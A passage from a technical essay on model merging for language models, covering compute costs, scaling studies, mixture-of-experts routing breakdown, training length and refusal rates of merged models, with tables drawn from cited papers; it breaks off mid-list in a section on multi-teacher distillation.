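The larger tests can detect smaller differences and rarer failures than 3,136 prompts can. If 10% of a model's answers are unsafe, an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 11% requires about 14,700 prompts for each of the two models. Salad-Bench, with 1,817 prompts, can reliably detect only a rise of about three points. A developer who sees no unsafe answers to 300,000 prompts can be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000 on prompts of that kind. Attackers will look for other kinds, and Song and Zheng call exhaustive testing intractable.

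A single merged model needs no more safety tests than a jointly trained one. For a developer who has used thousands of GPU-hours on reinforcement learning, even a 300,000-prompt test adds little compute. But for an 8-billion-parameter model, the same test would take almost four times the 4.4 GPU-hours estimated earlier for DPO. Tests matter more for someone who downloaded the source models, since they probably know less about how those models behave than someone who trained them.

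The compute needed for merging grows with the number of trade-offs, because each merged model needs its own tests. Testing 100 merged models on 300,000 prompts each would take about 1,670 GPU-hours, more than three times the 504 that Li and colleagues list for training three source models. One hundred jointly trained models would need the same tests, on top of 16,800 GPU-hours of training. Joint training would take about 33 times as many GPU-hours as merging without testing, but between 8 and 9 times as many with testing included (about 18,500 compared with 2,200).

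## Merging as models grow larger

Merging a larger model takes more compute, but still a negligible share of the compute used for training. Even at 64 billion weights, reading eight source models and their base takes about 19 minutes at the disk speed assumed earlier. The quality of the merged model may also change with size. If larger models lose less quality when merged, a developer gets a better result for the same share of compute and may not need the more elaborate merging rules.

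### Tests from 1 to 64 billion parameters

Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) published the first systematic test of how merging changes as models grow larger, *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* They used pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Google's PaLM-2 at 1, 8, 24 and 64 billion parameters. They fully fine-tuned eight source models from each of these eight base models, one per type of task, such as summarisation, sentiment analysis or multiple-choice questions. For each base model, they merged two, four, six or eight of its source models at a time, using averaging, task arithmetic, TIES, and DARE combined with TIES. With three random choices of tasks per setting, this came to 384 merges and about 9,000 evaluations.

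The scores below are relative to the source models, so a score of 1 means the merged model does as well on each task as the model trained for it. The merges use task arithmetic. The multitask model was trained jointly on all eight types of task.

| | 1B | 8B | 24B | 64B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain base, two source models | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Plain base, eight source models | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
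| Plain base, multitask model | 0.87 | 1.06 | 1.20 | 0.96 |
| Tuned base, two source models | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Tuned base, eight source models | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Tuned base, multitask model | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

(The paper's text gives the drops from 0.66 to 0.39 and from 0.91 to 0.86 as results for 8B models, but its tables list them under 1B.)

Scores rose with size in all four rows of merges, but the choice of base model mattered more. An eight-way merge of 1B models from the instruction-tuned base scored 0.86, while the same merge at 64B from the plain base scored 0.67. Instruction tuning the base took up to 60,000 steps, and fine-tuning all eight source models took 16,000 at the default of 2,000 each. Most developers who align a model already have a tuned base, so they wouldn't count the instruction-tuning steps as part of the compute for merging.

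Joint training still did better than eight-way merging on the training tasks at every size. With the tuned base, its lead shrank from 0.10 at 1B to 0.06 at 64B. The appendix gives neither GPU-hours nor the length of the multitask run, so it doesn't show which approach took less compute.

Relative scores can make large models look easier to merge than they are. Suppose a small model scores 50 before fine-tuning and 80 after, and a merge scores 65. The merge keeps half of the gain and has a relative score of 0.81. If a large model scores 85 before and 90 after, a merge that keeps none of the gain has a relative score of 0.94. The tuned PaLM-2 models may well have had less to gain from fine-tuning, but the results tables omit the base models' scores on the training tasks, so readers can't calculate what share of the gain the merges kept. Another problem is that some of the source models from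 the plain base seem to have been weak, since at 24B the multitask model beat them on their own tasks by 20%.

Unlike alignment objectives, the tasks also have reference answers and shouldn't conflict, since getting better at labelling news topics doesn't require a model to get worse at summarising. In Wu and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, merging did better than joint training at 4B but worse at 8B, so an advantage for larger models may not carry over to other kinds of training.

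### Tasks outside the training data

Yadav and colleagues also tested the models on four types of task that none of them had trained on, such as completing sentences and judging whether one statement follows from another. On these tasks, a score of 1 means matching the base model. The table shows the range of scores across the four merging rules for merges of eight source models from the tuned base.

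| | 1B | 8B | 24B | 64B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged models | 1.05 | 1.02–1.04 | 1.16–1.18 | 1.09–1.10 |
| Multitask model | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.18 | 1.05 |

According to the paper, merges of more than six large source models generalise better than the multitask model. Its tables support this at 64B, but at 24B the best merge only ties with the multitask model. The lead at 64B also reflects a weaker multitask model, which improved on its base by 5% there, compared with 18% at 24B. The three random selections of tasks don't reduce the effect of chance in this comparison, because there are only eight types of task and an eight-way merge always uses all of them.

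With the plain base, the multitask model generalised much better than the merged models. At 64B, it improved on the base by 72%, compared with 35% for the best eight-way merge.

### Choosing a merging rule at scale

Yadav and colleagues conclude that the merging rules perform alike on large instruction-tuned models, so plain averaging can be enough. They suggest that large models have far more parameters than the limited training data requires, which leaves less interference for a clever rule to fix. These are the scores on the training tasks with eight source models:

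| | Tuned 1B | Tuned 8B | Tuned 24B | Tuned 64B | Plain 64B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| TIES | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| DARE with TIES | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.67 |

The gap between the best and worst merging rules doesn't shrink steadily with model size. It is 0.03 at 1B and 8B, 0.15 at 24B and zero at 64B. The claim that the rules converge is therefore based on one size of one model family, and even at that size TIES scores lower than the other rules on the plain base.

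If averaging is enough, a developer saves compute mainly by skipping the search for a scaling factor, since the merge itself takes little compute under any of the four rules. By the earlier estimates, testing ten factors on a 70B model would take about 7 GPU-hours, or 68 with long answers. But an equal average gives only one trade-off, so a developer who wants a different balance still has to choose mixing weights.

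Avoiding merging rules that run the models would save the most compute and memory. With five 70B source models, Expert Merging would need about 1.12 terabytes of GPU memory, or fourteen 80 GB processors, at the estimated 16 bytes per parameter. Yadav and colleagues left out Fisher merging, RegMean and other rules that run the models because they take too much computation at scale. Their results therefore show that averaging matched three other low-compute rules at 64B, but not whether it matches the rules they left out.

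More recent tests on smaller open models include merging rules that decompose whole matrices. Hitit and colleagues merged random sets of public fine-tuned models, many with overlapping or conflicting purposes, and averaged accuracy over 16 benchmarks. The table gives the change in average accuracy from the base model, in percentage points, for merges of eight models.

| | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
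|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | +0.66 | +1.60 | +0.64 | +0.56 |
| TIES | +0.18 | +0.23 | +0.22 | +0.04 |
| Model Stock | +0.05 | +0.35 | −0.01 | +0.03 |
| TSVM | −0.03 | −2.70 | −1.91 | −3.26 |
| Iso-C | −0.99 | −3.60 | −4.58 | −1.64 |

The results of both studies favour simple rules, but they differ on how much the choice matters. In the PaLM-2 tests, TIES and task arithmetic tied at 8B. In tests by Hitit and colleagues, task arithmetic gained more than TIES on all four models, and the two matrix rules, TSVM and Iso-C, made performance worse. They found that these two rules move the weights much further from the base than the other rules do, possibly beyond the region where averages of fine-tuned models keep working.

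Larger models weren't consistently easier to merge either. Task arithmetic gained more on the larger Llama model and slightly less on the larger Qwen model, while TSVM lost more on the larger model in both families. The comparison is rough because each base model had its own set of twelve fine-tuned versions.

The source models probably explain part of the disagreement. When Hitit and colleagues merged models for mathematics and medicine, which have clearly separate roles, the merged model was almost as good as those merged within each field. TSVM also beat plain averaging in Yang and colleagues' alignment benchmark, although much of its lead came from refusing fewer harmless requests. A developer with one source model per objective may therefore still want to try TSVM. Merging five 70B source models this way would take a little over two hours on one GPU at the speed assumed earlier.

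### Mixture-of-experts models

PaLM-2 is a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. Many of the largest models now use a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many sub-networks (the "experts", which are unrelated to source models) and a small router that sends each token to a few of them. The router multiplies a token's internal state $x$ by a matrix $W$, applies the softmax function to get probabilities, and picks the sub-networks with the highest probabilities.

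Averaging two routers averages their scores, which can send a token to a sub-network that neither source model would have used. Suppose each token goes to the highest-scoring of three sub-networks. For a given token, one source model scores them (3, 2.8, 0) and sends it to the first, while the other scores them (0, 2.8, 3) and sends it to the third. The averaged scores are (1.5, 2.8, 1.5), so the merged router sends the token to the second.

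Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Merging Breaks Routing*, call this kind of failure routing breakdown. They merged a mathematics model and a coding model, both fine-tuned from the small open model OLMoE, and found that 50.11% of routing decisions differed from those of the source models. Almost every token (99.98%) took a different route in at least one of the 16 layers. Putting a source model's router into the merged model recovered much of the lost performance, and putting the merged router into a source model made that model worse. These results are good evidence that the router causes much of the damage.

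The 50.11% figure may overstate how far the routes diverge. The paper reports 8.02 mismatches per token, which is 50.11% of 16, so each layer seems to count as one decision. OLMoE picks eight sub-networks in each layer, so if a single different choice counts as a mismatch, the other seven could still be the same.

To repair the router, Huang and colleagues look for a matrix $W_m$ whose probabilities stay close to those of each source router on that source model's own inputs:

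$$\min_{W_m} \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_i}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(W_i x)\,\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(W_m x)\big)\big].$$

A quadratic approximation turns this into a weighted average of the source routers that gives the most weight to the directions that most affect routing. The exact weighting for one OLMoE layer would be a matrix with about 17 billion entries, so the method solves the equations iteratively without building the matrix. The method needs no gradient training, and Huang and colleagues report consistent improvements on mathematics and code. But like Fisher merging and RegMean, it requires running the source models on sample prompts.

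*Is Retraining-Free Enough?* (2026) reports a similar problem in a different procedure, merging sub-networks inside a single model to make it smaller. It found that the routing choices of Qwen3-30B-A3B before and after compression diverged more in deeper layers.

Merging can also work without repair in much larger models. In *Assembly of Experts*, Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues (2025) merged two mixture-of-experts models from DeepSeek with 671 billion parameters each: V3-0324, which answers directly, and R1, which reasons at length first. They tried many mixing weights, sometimes merging everything and sometimes only the expert sub-networks, and none of the merged models was broken.

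Their best-known merge, R1T-Chimera, takes its routed sub-networks from R1 and everything else, including the router, from V3-0324. It scored about as well as R1 while generating about 40% fewer tokens, which makes it cheaper to serve. Keeping one parent's router avoids averaging routers, but that can't explain why the full merges also worked. DeepSeek-V3 doesn't use softmax to score its sub-networks, and it relies less on a training penalty to balance their load. Huang and colleagues blame both softmax and load balancing for routing breakdown, so these differences may have helped the merges work.

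Merging needs little hardware. The program goes through 91,991 tensors one at a time, and at one byte per weight it has to read 1.34 terabytes, which would take about 22 minutes at the speed assumed earlier. Testing the merged model needs more, because the whole model has to fit in GPU memory. Klagges and colleagues used servers with eight GPUs each, and the smaller server had 752 GB of GPU memory in total.

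These results are encouraging, but they come from merging two parent models and from the developers' own tests of mathematics and conversation. Klagges and colleagues also cite earlier work that found it hard to shorten the answers of merged 14B and 32B models without hurting their reasoning, so size alone doesn't guarantee a good merge.

Some behaviour also changed abruptly with the mixing weights. When R1's share reached 50.4%, the merged models began to produce the marker that ends R1's reasoning, and answers became much longer around the same point. If a behaviour such as refusing a request changed this abruptly, a developer couldn't use the mixing weights to adjust it gradually.

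### Models without a shared base

Merging is much harder when the source models come from different pretraining runs. If they also differ in shape, a program has to expand the smaller model or cut down the larger one before it can average their weights. *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging* (2026) treats it as an open question how to do this with little compute and memory and no further training.

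Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, study the simpler case of two models with the same architecture. After reordering the units to match, they train further transformations of both models that leave their outputs unchanged. At each training step, they pick a random point on the line between the two models, measure the loss there and adjust the transformations to reduce it.

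| Pair of models | Loss barrier before alignment | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 4.99 | 0.37 |
| Pythia 1B | 4.60 | 0.23 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3.74 | 0.18 |
| HF 1.8B | 7.50 | 0.55 |
| OLMo 7B | 8.10 | 1.53 |

Larger Pythia models had lower barriers in this range, but OLMo's barrier was more than eight times that of a Pythia pair of about the same size. The Pythia pair's barrier of 0.18 means that perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, rises by about 20% at the worst point, compared with a factor of 4.6 for OLMo. Li and Shen suggest that training data, initialisation and optimisation matter as well as size.

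The merged models probably work less well than the low barriers suggest. Li and Shen trained the alignment on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured the barriers on held-out text from the same collection. A mix with only 10% of one Pythia 6.9B model had a perplexity of 9.7, compared with about 13 for each original. The alignment doesn't change what the originals do, so this improvement must come from fitting the mixtures to WikiText. On other tests, the merged models did much worse. At 1B, accuracy on science questions fell from 83.9% to 64.4% on one benchmark and from 56.7% to 37.2% on another, where guessing would score about 25%.

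Aligning the 7-billion-parameter pairs took about a day on four A6000 GPUs, or 96 GPU-hours. The settings imply about 164 million training tokens, more than the 100 million in the earlier DPO example. A developer merging models with different bases would therefore need roughly the compute of another preference-training run to make them compatible, and could still lose much of what the models had learned.

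## Merging more models, and models trained further apart

Source models are much easier to merge when they share a base, but a developer can still merge too many of them or train them for too long. Each extra source model also needs its own training run, and longer runs use more compute.

### A scaling law for the number of source models

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, trained nine source models from each of seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Five covered areas of mathematics, three covered sciences and one covered code. The researchers merged different sets of them by averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE, which gave 10,866 merged models in total, and fitted this formula to the results:

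$$\mathbb{E}[L \mid N, k] = L_* + B N^{-\beta} + \frac{A_0 N^{-\gamma}}{k+b}.$$

Here $N$ is the size of the base model in billions of parameters (not the number of source models, as in earlier formulas), and $k$ is the number of source models in the merge. The other symbols are:

- $L$, the cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages it over the possible choices of $k$ source models from the nine.
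- $L_*$, the loss that would remain with an infinitely large base and infinitely many source models.
- $B$ and $\beta$, which set how much loss a smaller base adds and how fast that loss falls with size.
- $A_0$ and $\gamma$, which do the same for the loss that comes from merging only a few models.
- $b$, a correction for small values of $k$.

The $1/k$ term comes from averaging. Suppose the task vectors are random draws with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The average of $k$ draws is $\mu$ plus a random deviation with covariance $\Sigma/k$. Near $\theta_{\text{base}} + \mu$, the loss is roughly a constant plus a linear and a quadratic term in that deviation. The linear term averages out to zero, and the quadratic term leaves

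$$\frac{1}{2k}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H\Sigma),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. If a single source model has an excess loss of 0.12, a merge of two should have 0.06 and a merge of four 0.03.

The formula explains about 98% or more of the variation in most of the published fits. Merging five source models gave about 85% of the improvement from going from one to nine, and merging six gave 90%. Wang and colleagues could predict the rest of the curve from the results for one, two and four source models. But the size of the base mattered much more than the number of source models. With a 0.5B base, going from one source model to nine lowered the average loss from 0.816 to 0.739. With a 32B base and all nine merged, the loss was 0.430.

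The claim that most of the gain comes from the first five or six models may depend on the pool having only nine models. In a further test with sixteen domains on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the loss fell from 0.777 with two source models to 0.644 with sixteen. Six models achieved only 54% of that improvement, and ten were needed to pass 80%. The same formula fits, but $b$ has to be about 5 instead of close to zero, so the gains level off much later.

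### What the GPU-hours leave out

Wang and colleagues say merging approaches the performance of joint supervised fine-tuning with "negligible GPU-hours". Their cost table lists between 1.1 and 1.4 GPU-hours for merging nine source models at all seven sizes combined, counting only the merge itself.

The source models trained on about 236,000 examples for two passes. If the average example had 5,000 tokens, which is plausible for worked solutions by a reasoning model, training the nine 72B models took about 700 GPU-hours at 400 trillion operations per second. Averaging them took 38 minutes. By the $6PD$ rule, one joint run on the same examples would take the same compute as training the source models, so merging saves no compute here for a developer who has to train them for a single merge.

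### Where to stop

Training compute rises in proportion to $k$, but adding one more source model to a merge of $k$ lowers the expected loss by only

$$\frac{A}{(k+b)(k+1+b)},$$

where $A = A_0N^{-\gamma}$. This falls roughly as $1/k^2$. For chemistry, the fit for plain averaging gives $A = 0.122$ at every size and $b = 0$. The table assumes that each source model takes 1,000 GPU-hours to train, close to the average for Wu and colleagues' 4B models.

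| Source models | Training, GPU-hours | Loss above the floor | Gain from the last one added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.122 | – |
| 2 | 2,000 | 0.061 | 0.061 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 0.041 | 0.020 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 0.024 | 0.006 |
| 6 | 6,000 | 0.020 | 0.004 |
| 8 | 8,000 | 0.015 | 0.002 |

A developer with 4,000 GPU-hours can merge at most four source models. With 8,000, the best number depends on how else the developer could use the compute. If another use of 1,000 GPU-hours would lower the loss by 0.005, the developer should stop at five models, because the sixth lowers it by only 0.004.

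One such use is a larger base model. Suppose the source models in the table have 7 billion parameters, so 14B models take 2,000 GPU-hours each. For the same training compute, merging eight 7B models would give a chemistry loss of 0.806, and merging four 14B models would give 0.761, but the merged 14B model would take twice as much compute to serve.

The formula predicts an average over random sets of source models, but a developer merges only one set. For chemistry at 72B, the paper's fitted variance implies a standard deviation of 0.066 across sets of five models. That is about sixteen times the expected gain from adding a sixth model, so choosing the right models matters far more than adding another.

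### The case for an upper limit

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do More Experts Fail?*, argue that there is an upper bound on how many models are worth merging. They assume that the changes in each source model have variance $\sigma^2$ and that any two source models have correlation $\rho$. The average of $n$ models then has variance

$$\sigma^2\Big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\Big),$$

which approaches $\sigma^2\rho$ as $n$ grows. If every new model must lower the variance by at least $\Delta$, they conclude that $n \le \sigma^2(1-\rho)/\Delta$.

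This bound is too high. The $n$th model lowers the variance by $\sigma^2(1-\rho)/(n(n-1))$, so the ratio limits $n(n-1)$ rather than $n$. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, $\rho = 0$ and $\Delta = 0.05$, the published bound allows 20 models, but the sixth already lowers the variance by less than the required amount. The variance also falls as $1/n$, like the loss in the scaling law, so the argument supports diminishing returns but doesn't show that a merge gets worse beyond some number of models.

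A second argument uses Gaussian width, a measure of the size of the low-loss region of weight settings. The paper gives the width for $M$ models as $\sqrt{2\epsilon\sum_{i=1}^{M} 1/\lambda_i}$, where $\epsilon$ is the tolerated loss and $\lambda_i$ is the curvature in the $i$th direction. It concludes that each model adds less width than the one before, because the square root is concave. But it also suggests that later models move in directions of lower curvature, which makes each new $1/\lambda_i$ larger. If those terms grow fast enough, each model adds more width than the one before.

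The experiments are more convincing than the proofs. They used LoRA source models for Gemma-2-2B and two methods that search for good merges, GENOME and Model Swarms. These are the averages over six tests of knowledge, mathematics, code, common sense and emotion recognition:

| Source models | GENOME | Model Swarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40.6 | 40.3 |
| 4 | 42.7 | 42.8 |
| 6 | 42.8 | 42.5 |
| 8 | 42.5 | 42.3 |
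| 10 | 42.4 | 42.6 |

Scores rose by more than two points from two models to four and then stayed within about half a point. Despite the paper's title, merging saturated rather than failed, at about the same number of models as in the nine-domain experiments.

### How the average can improve while every objective loses

Neither pattern reveals how much of its own training each source model keeps. Suppose there are nine objectives, the task vectors are at right angles, and each loss is a quadratic with its minimum at that objective's source model. An equal average of $k$ models contains $1/k$ of each change, so each objective in the merge keeps

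$$1 - \Big(1-\frac{1}{k}\Big)^2 = \frac{2}{k} - \frac{1}{k^2}$$

of the gain from its own training. Objectives outside the merge gain nothing. Averaged over all nine objectives, the gain is $(2 - 1/k)/9$.

| Source models merged | Gain kept by each objective in the merge | Average gain over nine objectives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 11% |
| 2 | 75% | 17% |
| 5 | 36% | 20% |
| 9 | 21% | 21% |

The average improves with exactly the $1/k$ tail of the scaling law, even though each objective retains less of its own gain as $k$ grows. At $k = 1$, the average is low because eight of the nine objectives have no source model. Mixing weights that sum to more than one, like those of Wu and colleagues, would reduce the dilution of each objective's gain but risk more interference.

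The same thing happened when *Model Merging Scaling Laws* tested five source models for Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary benchmarks. The mean score over all tests rose from 0.411 for single source models to 0.469 for the task arithmetic merge of all five. The table compares that merge with the best source model on each test.

| Test | Best source model | Average source model | All five merged |
|---|---|---|---|
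| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 83.5% | 36.9% | 67.9% |
| Coding (HumanEval+) | 54.3% | 29.6% | 42.1% |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 54.5% | 25.1% | 25.1% |
| Refusing harmful requests (HarmBench) | 81.6% | 47.6% | 42.8% |

The merge scored well below the specialist on all four tests. On refusals, it also did worse than the average of the five source models, four of which had no special safety training.

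The mathematics model seems to account for most of the drop in refusals. A merge of the safety, code and instruction-following models refused 83.4% of harmful requests, but adding the mathematics model cut this to 47.2%. A four-model merge with the multilingual model instead of the mathematics model still refused 74.4%. The results also vary between base models. All the published merges for Gemma-2-2B refused at least 80%, including those without the safety model.

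*An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (2026) reports that some combinations of tasks fail badly under every merging method tested. These failures correlate strongly with differences in how the source models represent their inputs, and hardly at all with conflicts between their weights. If this holds for alignment objectives, developers couldn't rely on comparing task vectors to find the models that damage safety, and would have to test the combinations.

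When no objective may be sacrificed, the developer should set a minimum for harmlessness and compare only the merges that meet it, rather than judge merges by their average score. If the minimum is a refusal rate of 80%, only three of the 26 Llama-3.1-8B merges pass, and the five-way merge does not. Of the three, the merge of the code, instruction-following and safety models covers the most objectives. It beats the five-way merge on coding and instruction following, but scores 51.0% on school mathematics, compared with 67.9% for the five-way merge. A larger mixing weight for the safety model might have given a better compromise, but these tests gave every source model the same weight.

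This also changes when to stop adding models. A developer with five required objectives can't leave out the fifth source model just because it has little effect on the average. The scaling law is more useful for deciding how many optional skills to add, provided each one passes the same safety test.

### Training the source models for too long

Source models that do better on their own tasks don't always produce a better merge. Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, trained image classifiers on eight tasks for between 2 and 2,048 steps and merged models trained for the same number of steps. Going from 256 steps to 2,048 raised the source models' average accuracy from 88.4% to 90.0%, but the merged models' accuracy fell from 72.7% to 69.8% with task arithmetic, from 72.6% to 69.6% with DARE, and from 75.8% to 73.8% with TIES.

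The same pattern appeared with T5 models on seven language tasks. With fully fine-tuned T5-Base models, every merging rule except plain averaging performed best at 256 training steps. Task arithmetic also performed best at an intermediate training length with T5-Large and T5-3B, so the effect persisted up to 3 billion parameters.

Horoi and colleagues attribute the decline to memorisation. After the first 100 steps in the vision experiments, the hardest 10% of examples accounted for more than half of the remaining loss. To measure memorisation, the researchers compared the confidence of models trained with and without particular examples. The difference grew from 0.21 at 256 steps to 0.45 at 2,048 for hard examples, but stayed near zero for easy ones. Fitting unusual examples changed the weights in task-specific ways, conflicts between task vectors increased, and the merged models mostly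 forgot the hard examples. But removing those examples from the training data made the merges worse.

The remedy they tested is to stop each run when its validation accuracy stops improving.

| | Source models | Averaging | Task arithmetic | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision, 2,048 steps | 89.9 | 65.9 | 69.8 | 73.8 |
| Vision, early stopping | 87.9 | 64.5 | 72.6 | 74.7 |
| Vision with LoRA, 2,048 steps | 87.6 | 60.3 | 61.1 | 50.7 |
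| Vision with LoRA, early stopping | 87.9 | 65.6 | 68.0 | 67.1 |
| T5-Base, 2,048 steps | 82.0 | 65.0 | 70.1 | 72.2 |
| T5-Base, early stopping | 81.3 | 62.8 | 74.0 | 77.0 |

The T5 runs in the last row stopped early, after an average of 269 steps. Early stopping cut training steps by 87% and raised the score of the TIES merge by almost five points. Overtraining was more damaging with LoRA, especially when merging with TIES, although higher-rank adapters lost less.

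### Conflicting results on newer language models

Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, ran a similar test on Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters. Using a compressed base, they trained LoRA adapters for mathematics, code, instruction following, multilingual tasks and safety. For each adapter, they found the training length with the lowest validation loss and saved versions trained for between a quarter and five times that length.

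Plain averaging worked best when the source models were trained for no more than three quarters of the optimal length. At five times the optimal length, it had lost 14 to 23 points of average accuracy. TIES did best with longer training, at 1.5 to 3 times the optimum for the two smaller models and 3 to 5 times for the largest. The longer training raised its accuracy by 2.5 to 8.7 points but multiplied the training compute.

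This contradicts Horoi and colleagues' results for TIES. Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that their larger models and higher LoRA rank explain the difference. The two groups may also define overtraining differently. Validation loss can start rising while accuracy is still improving, because a model becomes more confident in its mistakes. Training for twice as long as it takes to reach the lowest validation loss could therefore still be within the range that Horoi and colleagues recommend.

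Kozodoi and colleagues also measured how often the merged models refused harmful requests, in percent:

| | 0.25 × optimum | Optimum | 3 × optimum | 5 × optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, averaging | 5.0 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 3.0 |
| 2B, TIES | 35.0 | 36.0 | 16.5 | 23.5 |
| 2B, DARE with TIES | 34.0 | 37.5 | 40.5 | 45.5 |
| 4B, averaging | 24.0 | 25.5 | 17.0 | 6.0 |
| 4B, TIES | 51.5 | 53.5 | 68.5 | 64.0 |
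| 4B, DARE with TIES | 50.0 | 53.5 | 60.0 | 61.5 |

They conclude that the recipe that improves accuracy also strengthens safety. For TIES, this holds at 4B but not at 2B, where tripling the training length cut the refusal rate by more than half. A developer who followed the recipe to improve accuracy could have lost most of the safety training without noticing.

In the same study, Kozodoi and colleagues measured linear mode connectivity directly. The average loss barrier between pairs of source models grew steadily with training but stayed below 0.35 at five times the optimum. They call this moderate and suggest that LoRA keeps the models close together. A barrier of 0.35 would still raise perplexity by about 42% at the worst point on the line between two models.

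### What longer reinforcement learning could do

Song and Zheng bound the error of a merge, and their bound grows with the distance between the source models. If longer reinforcement learning kept moving the models' weights in different directions, the guarantee would weaken, and the straight line between two models could eventually cross a region where models score badly on both objectives. The merge could still work under a weaker guarantee, though, and reinforcement learning seems to move the weights less than supervised fine-tuning does.

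Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enough is as good as a feast*, compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on Llama-3.1-8B. They trained source models for mathematics, code, instruction following, logic puzzles and ranking, then merged them in pairs. With TIES, models trained by supervised fine-tuning lost 19% of their performance on average, and models trained with GRPO lost 7.1%. In mathematics, the weights changed by a total of 6.5 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.78 after reinforcement learning. If the weights kept drifting at the same rate, a reinforcement learning run would have to be about eight times as long to change them as much.

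Ren and colleagues argue that the drift should also slow. Reinforcement learning scales each update by the advantage, which is the difference between an answer's reward and the average reward for that prompt. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ and earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the average size of the advantage is $2p(1-p)$. It falls from 0.5 when the model is right half the time to 0.095 when it is right 95% of the time. GRPO divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, so its updates shrink to 44% of their earlier size instead of 19%.

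The argument is weaker for alignment. A reward model for helpfulness can give different scores to two good answers, so the advantage doesn't have to approach zero as the model improves. It also doesn't have to approach zero if the developer keeps adding harder problems, as a long run would normally require.

Even the short runs didn't always merge well. The logic-puzzle model trained with reinforcement learning lost 24% to 56% of its score, depending on the merging rule. All five tasks had answers that a program could check, and none involved a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness.

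There is less evidence on training length in reinforcement learning. In *To Mix or To Merge*, separate training trailed joint training by about four points when each source run had 200 steps but roughly matched it at 400, so longer training helped over that range. With only two lengths compared, we can't tell where the benefit ends. The experiments also didn't measure how the loss barrier changes as reinforcement learning continues.

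A developer can look for the best training length by saving versions of each model during training and testing merges of them. Five source models with eight saved versions each give 32,768 possible combinations. Using versions from the same fraction of each run leaves only eight combinations. Testing those at 8 billion parameters would take less than one GPU-hour under the earlier assumptions for short answers. Storing all 40 versions would take 640 GB as full models or about 3 GB as adapters.

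## What developers of large models do

A developer with several source models can merge their weights or use distillation, which trains a student model to imitate all of them. Companies have published examples of both methods for models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Merging takes much less compute, but developers used distillation for several of the most recent large models.

### Weight merging at 560 billion parameters

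Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery, used weight merging to build LongCat-Flash-Thinking, a mixture-of-experts model. It has 560 billion parameters, of which an average of 27 billion are active for each token. In *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025), the company's LongCat team describe three stages of reinforcement learning:

1. Train separate source models for science and mathematics, coding, and agentic tasks, all from one fine-tuned checkpoint.
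2. Merge the source models into one model.
3. Train the merged model further with general reinforcement learning, to improve its robustness, safety and alignment with human preferences.

Meituan's team found that domains often interfered with one another when trained together. The team blames the way its system forms batches. The system is asynchronous, so it keeps generating text while it trains and starts each update as soon as enough answers are ready, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning waits for the longest answer in the batch. Typical answer lengths differ between domains, so the mix of domains can shift from one batch to the next. Training on one domain after another helped somewhat, but the team found it inefficient and couldn't easily go back to improve an earlier domain.

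Asynchronous training is more than three times as fast as synchronous training, and Meituan spent nearly 20% as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. Giving up asynchronous training would therefore have slowed a large amount of work. This gave Meituan a practical reason to train the domains separately, even if the source models took more GPU-hours in total than a joint run would have.

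The team call the merged model "nearly Pareto-optimal". As with rewarded soups, that claim holds only for a given training procedure, and a joint run with steadier batches might have done better. The finished model's scores are also weak evidence about the merge, because the general reinforcement learning that followed could have repaired some of the damage from merging, possibly including the kind of router damage that Huang and colleagues found in a much smaller mixture-of-experts model. One headline result, a 64.5% cut in the tokens used on a mathematics competition with no loss of accuracy, comes from teaching the model to use tools.

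Cohere built Command A, a 111-billion-parameter model released in 2025, by merging separately trained experts. Meta and Google had already averaged weights for Llama 3 and Gemma 2, but they averaged models from different versions of the same training stage, which makes one model more reliable but doesn't combine specialists.

The Korean company Upstage averaged weights in Solar Open 2, a mixture-of-experts model with 250 billion parameters, 15 billion of them active. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), the model's average score on more than 50 tests fell while the developers were extending the length of text it could handle. They merged four pretraining checkpoints, and the result scored higher than any single checkpoint. They later chose distillation instead of merging to combine twelve specialist models.

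### How multi-teacher on-policy distillation works

Multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD) starts with source models that share a vocabulary and a student, usually the checkpoint from which they all began. Each training step has four parts:

1. Assign each prompt to the source model that specialises in that kind of prompt, which acts as the teacher.
2. Have the student write an answer.
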